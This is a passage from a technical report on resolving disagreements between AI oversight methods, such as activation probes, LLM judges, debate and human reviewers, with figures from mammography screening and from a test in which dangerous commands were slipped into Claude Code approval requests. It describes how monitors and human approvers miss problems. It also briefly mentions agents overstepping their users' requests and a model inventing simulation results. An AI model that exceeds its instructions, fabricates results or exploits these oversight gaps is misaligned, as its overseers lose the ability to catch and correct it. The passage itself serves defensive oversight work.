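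The two kinds of judge mostly made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and collected the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The figures for the Decider were 86.5% and 47.9%.

If the costlier judge's verdict replaces the cheap one's, a cascade and the costlier judge always agree on the cases that the cascade sends on. They can differ only on the cases that the cheap judge keeps:

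cascade's accuracy − costlier judge's accuracy = share kept that only the cheap judge gets right − share kept that only the costlier judge gets right

If the costlier judge repeats the cheap judge's errors but also makes others, the cascade can outperform the costlier judge. But this gain was small here. On the panels that used graded ratings, the best cascades starting with Jev each kept at most 14 cases that only Jev got right. With the three original language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. However, on most panels, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much.

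Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes, since on the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. A probe and a language model might complement each other better than these two kinds of judge do, because both judges read the same text, while a probe has access to activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding a language model that was less accurate than the probe often improved the result, which suggests that their errors differed. But adding the probe did not make the best language model more accurate. A cascade will probably save a developer money, but the developer should measure whether it also improves verdicts before relying on it to do so.

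### Finding the point of dispute

A third verdict can break a tie without showing what the dispute is about. Jiang and colleagues instead had two models look for the *crux*, the premise, step or smaller question on which their answers depend. The procedure has four steps:

1. Two models answer a question independently, and the procedure continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux.
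3. Each updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns. A weaker model, the judge, then reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The researchers used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and 620 hard multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which exactly one model in the pair was right. The judges answered only 11% to 26% of the questions correctly by themselves. They reached the 62.1% accuracy mentioned earlier, compared with 49.2% with standard debate. This advantage over debate was 21.3 percentage points for GLM and Kimi but only 4.3 for GPT and Claude. When the judges read two independent sets of arguments, with no exchange between the models, their accuracy was 57.0%.

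The judges contributed very little to this result. The two models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Since the final answer was wrong in 38% of cases, about a third of the disputes must have ended with both models agreeing on the wrong answer. By the end of those disputes, the disagreement that had signalled a problem was gone. GPT-4o gave in especially readily, abandoning a right answer for a wrong one in 36% of its recorded moves.

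Always choosing the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than the whole procedure, but a developer would have to know which model that was. With stronger judges, debate scored about 3 to 4 points higher than the search for a crux. The test also left out questions that both models got wrong, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly trying to find the answer. A probe gives a score and no argument, so it could not take part.

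The crux may be useful even if the consensus is not, because it gives the developer a narrower question to check. The prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a model write a debate between two forecasters in which each exchange is more specific than the last. The model then restates each crux as a neutral question with two contradictory answers, without saying which forecaster held which answer. This makes it harder for the next checker to favour a side.

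A separate model can then check only the crux. The prompt in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) tells the checker to use only the listed evidence and not to accept an agent's own claims as proof. The checker must cite concrete support to approve a point and a concrete counterexample to reject it. Otherwise it must answer "unknown", and the program changes any verdict without valid evidence to "unknown".

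In the valve debate, the crux might be whether the valve's seal can withstand the higher pressure at the plant's highest temperature. A checker with the manufacturer's data sheet could answer that without reading the forty pages. If the seal cannot withstand it, the analysis is wrong whatever else it contains. If it can, the firm has dealt with one objection, but the probe may have flagged the analysis for another reason. If the data sheet does not cover that pressure and temperature together, the answer is "unknown" and the firm needs new evidence. Asking a second model to read the same sheet would not provide it.

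### Rerunning and rewording

Running the same method again shows whether its verdict depended on chance. In a small check, Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 cases, and it gave the same verdict on only 71. If the debate judge passes the valve analysis in one run and flags it in the next, its original disagreement with the probe meant less than it seemed to.

Getting the same verdict on repeated runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found almost no variation between runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, but they had set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so little variation was expected.

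Small changes of wording can show what a verdict depends on. One probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the verdict changed. For the valve analysis, the firm could replace alarming technical terms with neutral ones and run the probe again. It would have to feed the edited text through the model to get new activations, so the result would be based on the model reading the analysis rather than writing it.

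Searching for a better prompt may not be worth the effort. In that study, the choice of prompt made a large difference for some language models, especially small ones, but Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their own prompt and found no significant improvement.

### When to stop

It is a mistake to repeat checks until the methods agree and then treat that agreement like any other. Suppose A and B disagree about an output, the developer runs both again, and both pass it. In the best case, the errors in the second run are independent of those in the first, so the likelihood ratios can be multiplied. The ratio is 12.8 for the disagreement and 0.062 for the two passes, which gives 0.79, so the output has about a 0.08% chance of being bad. The chance is 0.006% for an output that both methods pass the first time. A developer who kept only the final result would therefore underestimate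 the chance that the output is bad by a factor of about 13.

Real reruns are worse than this, because a method that missed a problem once will often miss it again for the same reason. The danger is greatest when someone wants a particular answer. If C flags a bad output 70% of the time in independent runs, a firm that runs C up to five times, stopping at the first pass, has an 83% chance of getting the bad output passed.

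Rewriting the instructions until the judges agree has a similar flaw. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the most disputed clauses of several scoring guides without seeing any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among five judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance. Nakamura and colleagues had more success with clarified instructions, but they wrote the clarifications themselves.

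Even honest, independent checks have a drawback if the developer stops investigating an output as soon as one of them passes it. The table starts with the 29,950 disagreements and adds checks as accurate as C.

| Further checks | Outputs still flagged | Share bad | Bad outputs dropped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,950 | 1.3% | 0 of 380 |
| One | 1,745 | 15% | 114 |
| Two | 260 | 72% | 194 |
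| Three | 134 | 97% | 250 |

After three checks, almost all the outputs still flagged are bad, but the developer has dropped the flags on about two thirds of the bad outputs. Combining all the verdicts with Bayes' rule is better. If C passes an output and an equally accurate fourth method flags it, the output still has about a 5% chance of being bad, which may be too high to ignore.

The developer should fix the number of checks and the response to each result before seeing any of them. Pona and colleagues show how much a similar precaution matters when choosing thresholds for cascades meant to be at least 80% accurate. When they accepted any threshold that appeared to meet the target on sample data, the cascade fell short on new data in 43.6% of trials. When they required a statistical test that allowed for the number of thresholds tried, it fell short in 5.6%, but in about a third of trials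 no threshold passed the test.

The firm should stop running automated checks on the valve analysis when no result from the remaining checks would change its response, or when the cheapest useful check costs more than it would save. It should also stop when the only methods left share the weaknesses of those it has already used. If the dispute is still open then, the firm needs a different response, such as asking an engineer to examine the analysis.

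## When should a disagreement go to a human, and how reliable is the human's decision?

An engineer who examines the valve analysis can also be wrong. Human audit has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate like any other method, and the firm needs some idea of both before it lets the engineer settle the dispute. The best measurements come from breast screening, where programmes routinely refer disagreements between readers to a panel. Later tests show whether the panel was right, at least for the women it calls back.

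### Disputed mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either flags it, a panel of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to *recall* the woman (invite her for further tests). In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI software also read the mammograms of 54,991 women and could send a case to the panel by itself. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, Radiology, 2025) compared the panel's decisions according to who or what flagged the case. The panel discussed about 5,500 cases and recalled 1,348 women. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

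| Who flagged the case | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

The first four rows are all disagreements, but the fourth has about twenty times the yield of the second. A programme that can discuss only some of its disputed cases should start with those flagged by both the AI and one radiologist.

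The panel recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The panel seems to have mistrusted the software, and Dembrower and colleagues suggest that it relied less on the AI than on a fellow radiologist.

The figures don't prove it, though. The AI might flag a few cases with signs that radiologists recognise on a second look, and many with no sign they can see. A panel that applied the same standard to everyone would then recall only the few, and would find cancer in a good share of them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers mention this possibility and planned to look for missed cancers once enough time had passed.

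Those missed cancers matter because the table's last column leaves them out. It counts only cancers found after the panel recalled a woman, and women who are not recalled have no further tests. If just 1% of the AI-only cases that the panel dismissed were cancers, the panel would have missed about as many cancers in that group as it found.

### What happened to the women the panel dismissed

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They used mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with AI software from Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that each centre's rules would have referred to them. Because the mammograms were years old, the researchers knew who had developed cancer in the following 39 months.

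The pairs overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women it had wrongly flagged, but also on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Of the 2,400 women whose AI flags were dismissed, 3.9% had cancer at some point in the follow-up, more than twice the 1.6% rate among all women in the study.

Some of those 93 cancers may have been impossible to find at the time. Eighty of them appeared only between screenings or at the next screening. The researchers knew the location of 84 of the cancers, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those. In many cases, the readers also had a sensible reason to overrule the AI, since they could compare a mammogram with earlier ones and the AI could not.

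Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone who wants people to settle disagreements involving a probe. Before the pairs of reviewers made their decisions, the human reader, the AI or both had flagged 32% of the cancers that would appear between screenings. With two human readers, the figure was 15%. After the decisions, the figures were 9% and 6%. The reviewers removed most of the false alarms, as intended, but they also cut the AI's advantage on these cancers, which people find hard to see, from 17 percentage points to 3.

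A person who read the two identical denials in the experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues would have had no grounds to uphold the probe's flag on the lie. The engineer reviewing the valve analysis could be in the same position. If the engineer reads the forty pages, finds nothing odd and overrules the probe, that decision is good evidence against an engineering mistake but poor evidence against a problem that leaves no trace in the text.

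### What the extra referrals find

Adding a method creates more disagreements and therefore more work for reviewers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues measured this in a German screening unit with 15,356 women (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026).

| | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one radiologist | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
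| Added by the AI | 861 | 149 | 10 |

The AI led to 9.5% more cancers being found and 61% more discussions. Each extra cancer took about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls. For cases radiologists had flagged, the panel needed only about 13 discussions and 7 recalls per cancer.

Whether ten more cancers are worth this is partly a medical question. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that tends to grow slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some might never have caused harm. The AI also missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four of an aggressive type. The study had no long follow-up, and it reports a combined sensitivity of 100% for the three readers only because it could not count cancers that all three missed.

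*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a third study, in Aberdeen, where radiologists did not see the AI's recommendation until they had made their normal decision. Reviewers then examined the 1,345 cases where the AI recommended a recall and the radiologists had not. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. A panel had already discussed four of those 11 cases and decided against recall, so the AI's recommendation led people to correct the panel's decisions.

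These studies allow a rough comparison of how strict the reviewers were with cases that only the AI had flagged.

| Study | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues (Sweden) | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| de Vries and colleagues (Scotland) | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues (Germany) | 17% | 6.7% | 1.2 |

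The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of these cases as the Swedish and Scottish reviewers did, but found only slightly more cancers per flagged case. It would probably have found clearly more if the other reviewers had been dismissing many cancers that further tests could detect. This evidence is weak, because the programmes used different software and the Scottish and German figures rest on 11 and 10 cancers, but it suggests that telling reviewers to uphold more of a method's flags may mostly add false alarms.

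Reviews in Aberdeen were also quick. Nearly two thirds took 30 seconds or less, usually because an earlier mammogram showed the same harmless feature. AI outputs seldom have an earlier version whose outcome is known, and a forty-page output takes longer than 30 seconds to review.

### People who approve an AI agent's commands

People did much worse than the mammogram readers in a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, in which Claude Code asked them to approve each command before running it. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

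The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, the action monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to calculate how many both blocked and how many neither blocked.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

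All of these commands were dangerous, so the classifier was right in 800 of the 806 disagreements. The testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 errors, or 5%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder than average for people too.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The design also favours the classifier in some ways. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. The comparison uses only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers and the classifier would each have blocked.

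It is also a test of routine approval, which is a different task from auditing a disputed output. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. But fatigue is a plausible explanation, and in ordinary use people approve 97% of such requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires in this way and finds that sending every action to a person is less safe than sending fewer.

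People did far better in an independent experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve or block each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. The groups were so small that this gap could easily be due to chance.

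Several differences could explain why Yan's participants blocked 60% and Anthropic's testers 14%. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, each described in plain language, and had practised on examples. More than a third of the actions they saw needed blocking, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

### Reviewers adjust to what they expect

Reviewers' judgement can change considerably with how often they meet bad cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without revealing the proportion. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and wrongly recalled 2% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists caught 81% and wrongly recalled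 33%. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for recall without meaning to.

A recall had a likelihood ratio of about 39 in the original screening and about 2.5 in the study. Some of that difference could have other causes, since the study's radiologists had no earlier images or patient histories, and their decisions didn't affect patients. Even so, it is risky to assume that an engineer will have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in normal work as on a test set in which half of the analyses are bad. Probes and classifiers with fixed thresholds don't have this problem, although they have others.

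Sending people only disputed outputs should make them somewhat more attentive, because they will see bad outputs more often. In the running example, though, only 1.3% of disputed outputs are bad, so reviewers would still approve almost everything. Their attention could fade, as it apparently did among Anthropic's testers.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Suppose a developer sends the 29,950 disputed outputs from the running example, of which 380 are bad, to human reviewers. A careful reviewer flags 90% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. Another reviewer, who approves mostly by habit, flags 13.6% of bad outputs, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of good ones, about as often as Claude Code's users reject a request. Both reviewers make errors independently of methods A and B. Using a bad output again does 50 times as much harm as withholding a good one.

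| Reviewer | Chance the output is bad if the reviewer flags it | Chance it is bad if the reviewer passes it | Harm avoided per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 37% | 0.13% | 0.55 |
| Approves by habit | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.06 |

The careful reviewer's approval reduces the chance from 1.3% to about 0.13%, while the other reviewer's approval leaves it almost unchanged. A record that "a person approved this" would therefore be worth very little. The developer should send disputes to people only if the harm avoided exceeds the cost of their time. Here, the careful reviewer can cost nine times as much per review and still be the better choice.

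### Reviewers who defer to the AI

A person can work carefully and still give an uninformative verdict. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated which was right, then revised their estimate after reading an answer from GPT-4. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final verdict. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

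GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74%, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They would have done as well by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

Participants' explanations suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI and took finding nothing as confirmation. But a layperson who spends 20 minutes on evidence law will often find no contradiction even if the answer is wrong. The suggested research questions did not help much. Experts thought that on average only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

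The participants could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, since their confidence rose less in those cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, and experts might have done better than laypeople. But a better model makes deference more tempting, because a reviewer who always agrees with it will nearly always be right. That reviewer's verdicts will look accurate but contain no information about which outputs are bad.

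Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any form of oversight with simply deferring to the model. For disputed outputs, the equivalent baseline is a reviewer who always sides with one of the methods. If the engineer always agrees with the debate's verdict, asking the engineer adds nothing.

### Whether to show the earlier verdicts

Knowing an earlier opinion can sway even experts. Elmore and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, had 149 specialists diagnose skin samples twice, at least a year apart. The second time, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for some of the samples, one that was more or less severe than their own first diagnosis. Compared with specialists who saw no earlier diagnosis, those who saw a more severe one were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis,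 and those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder diagnosis.

Some dermatopathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing an earlier one. The effect was similar among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them, so a reviewer's claim to be impartial is not much use. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes the researchers' advice to withhold first opinions from second readers if the aim is an independent diagnosis.

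AI verdicts have a similar influence. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave their radiologists the AI's opinion on the same mammograms, the radiologists caught 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had caught. They also wrongly recalled 14% of healthy women, down from 33%. When individual radiologists changed a verdict after seeing the AI's, they almost always changed it from a flag to a pass.

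So showing the earlier verdicts has benefits, as the four overlooked cancers in Aberdeen also show. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports the same trade-off for AI judges. A false earlier verdict could change a judge's decision even when the judge could inspect the evidence, but suppressing the influence of earlier verdicts could also remove helpful corrections.

The firm can get most of both benefits by asking the engineer for two verdicts:

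1. The engineer receives the analysis, the evidence behind it and the definition of a bad output, without the methods' verdicts, and records a verdict and the reasons for it.
2. The engineer then sees what the probe and the debate concluded, along with the crux of the debate, and records a second verdict.

The engineer's first verdict should be combined with the methods' verdicts by Bayes' rule, because the methods have not influenced it. The second may well be more accurate, but treating it as independent would count the methods' verdicts twice. If the engineer changes the verdict, they should give reasons based on something in the analysis or the evidence, not just that the probe flagged the output.

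*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a small blind audit in which a person checked 30 verdicts by AI judges on whether an agent had done more than its user asked. The person saw the conversation and the relevant rules, but not the judge's verdict or which model the agent was. The sample included clear positives, clear negatives and borderline cases. Including clear cases is a useful precaution, because a reviewer who receives only disputed cases already knows that some method flagged a problem.

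The audit also shows why developers should not assume the human verdict is correct. On one of the three behaviours, the reviewer agreed with the judge in only 7 of 10 cases. In one of the disagreements, the reviewer had ignored certain file edits as unimportant, but the written rule covered any file edit, so the judge had applied it correctly. Without a written reason from the reviewer, the researchers could easily have counted this as the judge's error.

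### What else the auditor needs to see

Reviewers can judge only what they are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents that handle users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the approval request was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

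Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual commands. These rejections aren't necessarily correct, since users may just prefer another approach. But the gap suggests that users think harder about a description of what will happen than about a single command.

For the valve, the engineer should see the proposed pressure and temperature, the manufacturer's limits, the simulation log and the assumptions the conclusion depends on. The model's own summary should come last, if at all. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which one person argued for an answer to a human judge. Many of the judges' errors happened because that person obscured the relevant evidence, and a model's summary could do the same.

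### When the auditor cannot judge the output

The hardest disagreements are about outputs that no available person can judge as a whole, though a reviewer may still be able to check some parts. For example, an engineer may not know whether a simulation method is sound, but can count the runs in the log, compare the inputs with the data sheet, and check whether a cited standard contains the passage that the analysis relies on.

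Such narrow checks are far more informative when an output fails them than when it passes. Suppose 40% of bad analyses would fail a comparison with the log, but only 1% of good ones would. In the running example, an output that only A flags has a 1.2% chance of being bad. That chance rises to about 33% if the output fails the comparison, but falls only to 0.7% if it passes, because most bad analyses would pass too. Recchia's participants made the mistake of treating a search that found nothing as strong support. Before starting a check, the engineer should ask how likely it is to expose the problem if there is one.

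Several narrow checks can add up to a strong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the person as someone who carries out single checks on an AI's claim. What the process can guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries the check out wrongly. If these rates are a and e, a false claim survives one check with a probability of at most a + e, and k independent checks with a probability of at most

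(a + e)^k

With a at 60% and e at 10%, a false claim passes three checks up to 34% of the time, and ten checks less than 3% of the time. But the person's mistakes can also make a true claim fail. If a single failure is enough to reject a claim, ten checks could reject as many as 65% of true claims, so the engineer should repeat a failed check before acting on it. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. If the model invented a simulation and wrote consistent results for it, ten comparisons among those results would all pass.

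Reviewers also need a way to say that they don't know. The person in the audit of overeager agents could answer "can't tell" or mark a case as a tough call. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were more often right when they were more confident. Their judgements were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Accepting only those verdicts would leave most disputes open, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

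Asking several people can help if they judge separately. In the same experiments, small groups that voted after reading a debate, with each vote weighted by confidence, improved from 45.8% accuracy to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate instead, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. These were laypeople answering questions with two options, and their accuracy is too low to settle a dispute about a chemical plant, but the finding still supports collecting each person's verdict before they meet.

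Some disputes should not go to a person. If the methods disagree because "safe" has no agreed meaning, the engineer's verdict will only show which meaning that engineer prefers, so the firm needs to define the word first. If the engineer would read the same text as the debate judge, with no more evidence or expertise, the firm gets another noisy verdict that costs much more and is probably correlated with the judge's.

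The valve analysis is a good candidate for an audit, because the engineer can consult the log and the data sheet and because a mistake could have very serious consequences. But if everything the engineer can check is in order and no one at the firm can assess the simulation method, the right verdict is "can't tell", and the firm still has to decide what to do with the analysis.

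## When should the output be withheld, or used only with restrictions?

If the engineer answers "can't tell", the firm can set the analysis aside and leave the valve at its present pressure. It would then give up whatever the higher pressure would have earned. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the analysis is to be bad and how much damage a bad one would do.

### Chow's rule

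In 1970 Chow worked out when a system that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. The same argument works for AI outputs. Let p be the probability that an output is bad, given the verdicts on it. Using a bad output costs L, using a good one costs nothing, and withholding either costs c. The expected cost of using the output is pL, so the developer should withhold it when pL is greater than c, or

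p > c / L

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) fixes the penalty for an error at 1 and lets the penalty for abstaining vary from case to case. The harm from withholding does vary in practice, since withholding a drug warning might hurt someone and withholding a recipe rarely would. If withholding did harm only when the output was good, the threshold would become c / (L + c), which is almost unchanged when L is large.

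The table applies the rule to methods A and B, with 1 output in 1,000 bad and independent errors.

| Verdicts | Chance the output is bad | Withhold it if using a bad output costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 74% | 1.4 times as much as withholding |
| Only B flags | 1.4% | 71 times as much |
| Only A flags | 1.2% | 83 times as much |
| Both pass | 0.006% | 16,000 times as much |

If A is the probe and B the debate, the firm should withhold the valve analysis if an accident would cost more than 83 times as much as keeping the present pressure. An accident at a chemical plant very likely would. It might cost more than 16,000 times as much, and then the firm shouldn't rely on the analysis even if both methods had passed it.

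*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision under Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If a system should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. This answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

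Between 0.3% and 4.8% of A and B's disagreements are over bad outputs, depending on how their errors are correlated. This rough range is often enough to make a decision. A developer who has to treat all disagreements alike should withhold the outputs if using a bad one does more than about 300 times as much harm as withholding an output, and use them if it does less than about 21 times as much. The unknown correlation matters only between those figures.

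### Selective prediction

A developer who can't estimate c or L can choose a tolerable error rate instead. In *selective prediction*, a method gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the verdicts but also yields fewer verdicts.

The trade can be steep. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, had language models judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. These are the results on one benchmark:

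| Tolerated error rate | Share answered by Qwen2.5-7B | Share answered by Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

When the larger model had to give a verdict on every case, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Reducing its error rate to 5% left 93% of cases without a verdict.

When an oversight method gives no verdict on an output, the developer still has the output but has one fewer assessment of it.

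Confidence alone is also a poor guide when methods conflict. The probe and the debate judge might give conflicting verdicts about the valve, each with enough confidence to clear its threshold. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) distinguishes abstaining because the evidence conflicts from abstaining because a judge has low confidence, and uses a separate controller to decide whether to release a verdict. Gorbett and Jana likewise suggest treating disagreement between models as a reason to abstain.

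The model can instead be trained to abstain on its own, but this may achieve less than it appears to. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that models trained this way did better largely because they had become better at answering, not at choosing when to abstain.

### How *Trust or Escalate* sets its thresholds

A threshold that worked on past cases may fail on new ones, partly by bad luck in the sample. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that allows for this, also for judges that predict which of two AI replies people prefer. It has three steps:

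1. **Estimating confidence.** The judge reads several examples of one person's preferences, typically five, and gives a probability for each of the two new replies. It repeats this with examples from other people, and the method averages the probabilities. Confidence is low when these "simulated annotators" disagree.
2. **Calibrating the threshold.** The researchers take about 500 comparisons that people have labelled. Starting with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, they count how many comparisons the judge would answer and how many of its answers contradict the label. From these counts they calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. They keep lowering the threshold as long as the bound stays within the tolerated rate.
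3. **Escalating.** If a cheap model's confidence is below its threshold, a stronger model tries, with a threshold of its own. If the strongest model also falls short, the method abstains.

The bound in step 2 is the highest error rate that the data leave reasonably plausible. If the judge makes k errors in n answers, it is the largest R for which

P(k or fewer errors in n answers, given error rate R) ≥ δ

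where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, usually 10%. With no errors at all, the left side is (1 − R)ⁿ. Showing that the error rate is at most 10% then takes 22 answers without an error, and showing that it is at most 5% takes 45. For 0.1%, it takes 2,302. The method is therefore practical for error rates of a few per cent, but much less so for the rates a chemical plant would want.

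Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled data, the judge agrees with people at or above the target rate on the comparisons it answers. In one test on chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement, the method answered 63.2% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. When GPT-4 answered every comparison, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time. Letting GPT-4 answer whenever it stated a confidence above 85% met the target in 0.1% of the splits.

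On one dataset, simulated annotators reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. But the gap still fell to 0.113 when the researchers replaced the people's preferences in the examples with random ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from averaging over several prompts with examples, regardless of the preferences they contained.

### What the guarantee leaves open

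The guarantee covers only average agreement with human labels, so a particular verdict can be much less reliable than the target rate, and the labels themselves can be wrong. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 90% of the cases it answers, and the labels are right on 90% of those cases. If there are two possible answers, the judge's accuracy on those cases could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 100% if the judge disagrees with the labels exactly where they are wrong, and 80% if it repeats every labelling error and adds as many of its own.

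Random labelling errors mostly make such methods too cautious, because some correct verdicts look wrong. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the system abstained on nearly half of all cases when 5% of the labels were flipped at random. With 10% flipped, it answered only 8.5% of them, but it never exceeded its error limit. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports the same pattern and warns that systematic errors could instead make a threshold too lenient. For example, if the labellers overlook half of the judge's mistakes, a judge with a 10% error rate appears to have a 5% error rate.

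Systematic errors are the main worry on the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Even a judge with a valid guarantee of agreeing with people on those tasks could be wrong whenever the people are wrong.

Calibration also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tried a mild change, calibrating on replies from some chatbots and testing on replies from others, and the method still met its target in over 90% of runs. A change of task is more serious. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a judge may then still rank answers correctly, but a score of 0.8 may no longer mean an 80% chance of being right. An old threshold may still happen to work. When *CARE* (2026) moved thresholds for checking medical summaries from one dataset to another, they stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases. The formal guarantee covered none of these cases,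 and the paper advises recalibrating for each new domain.

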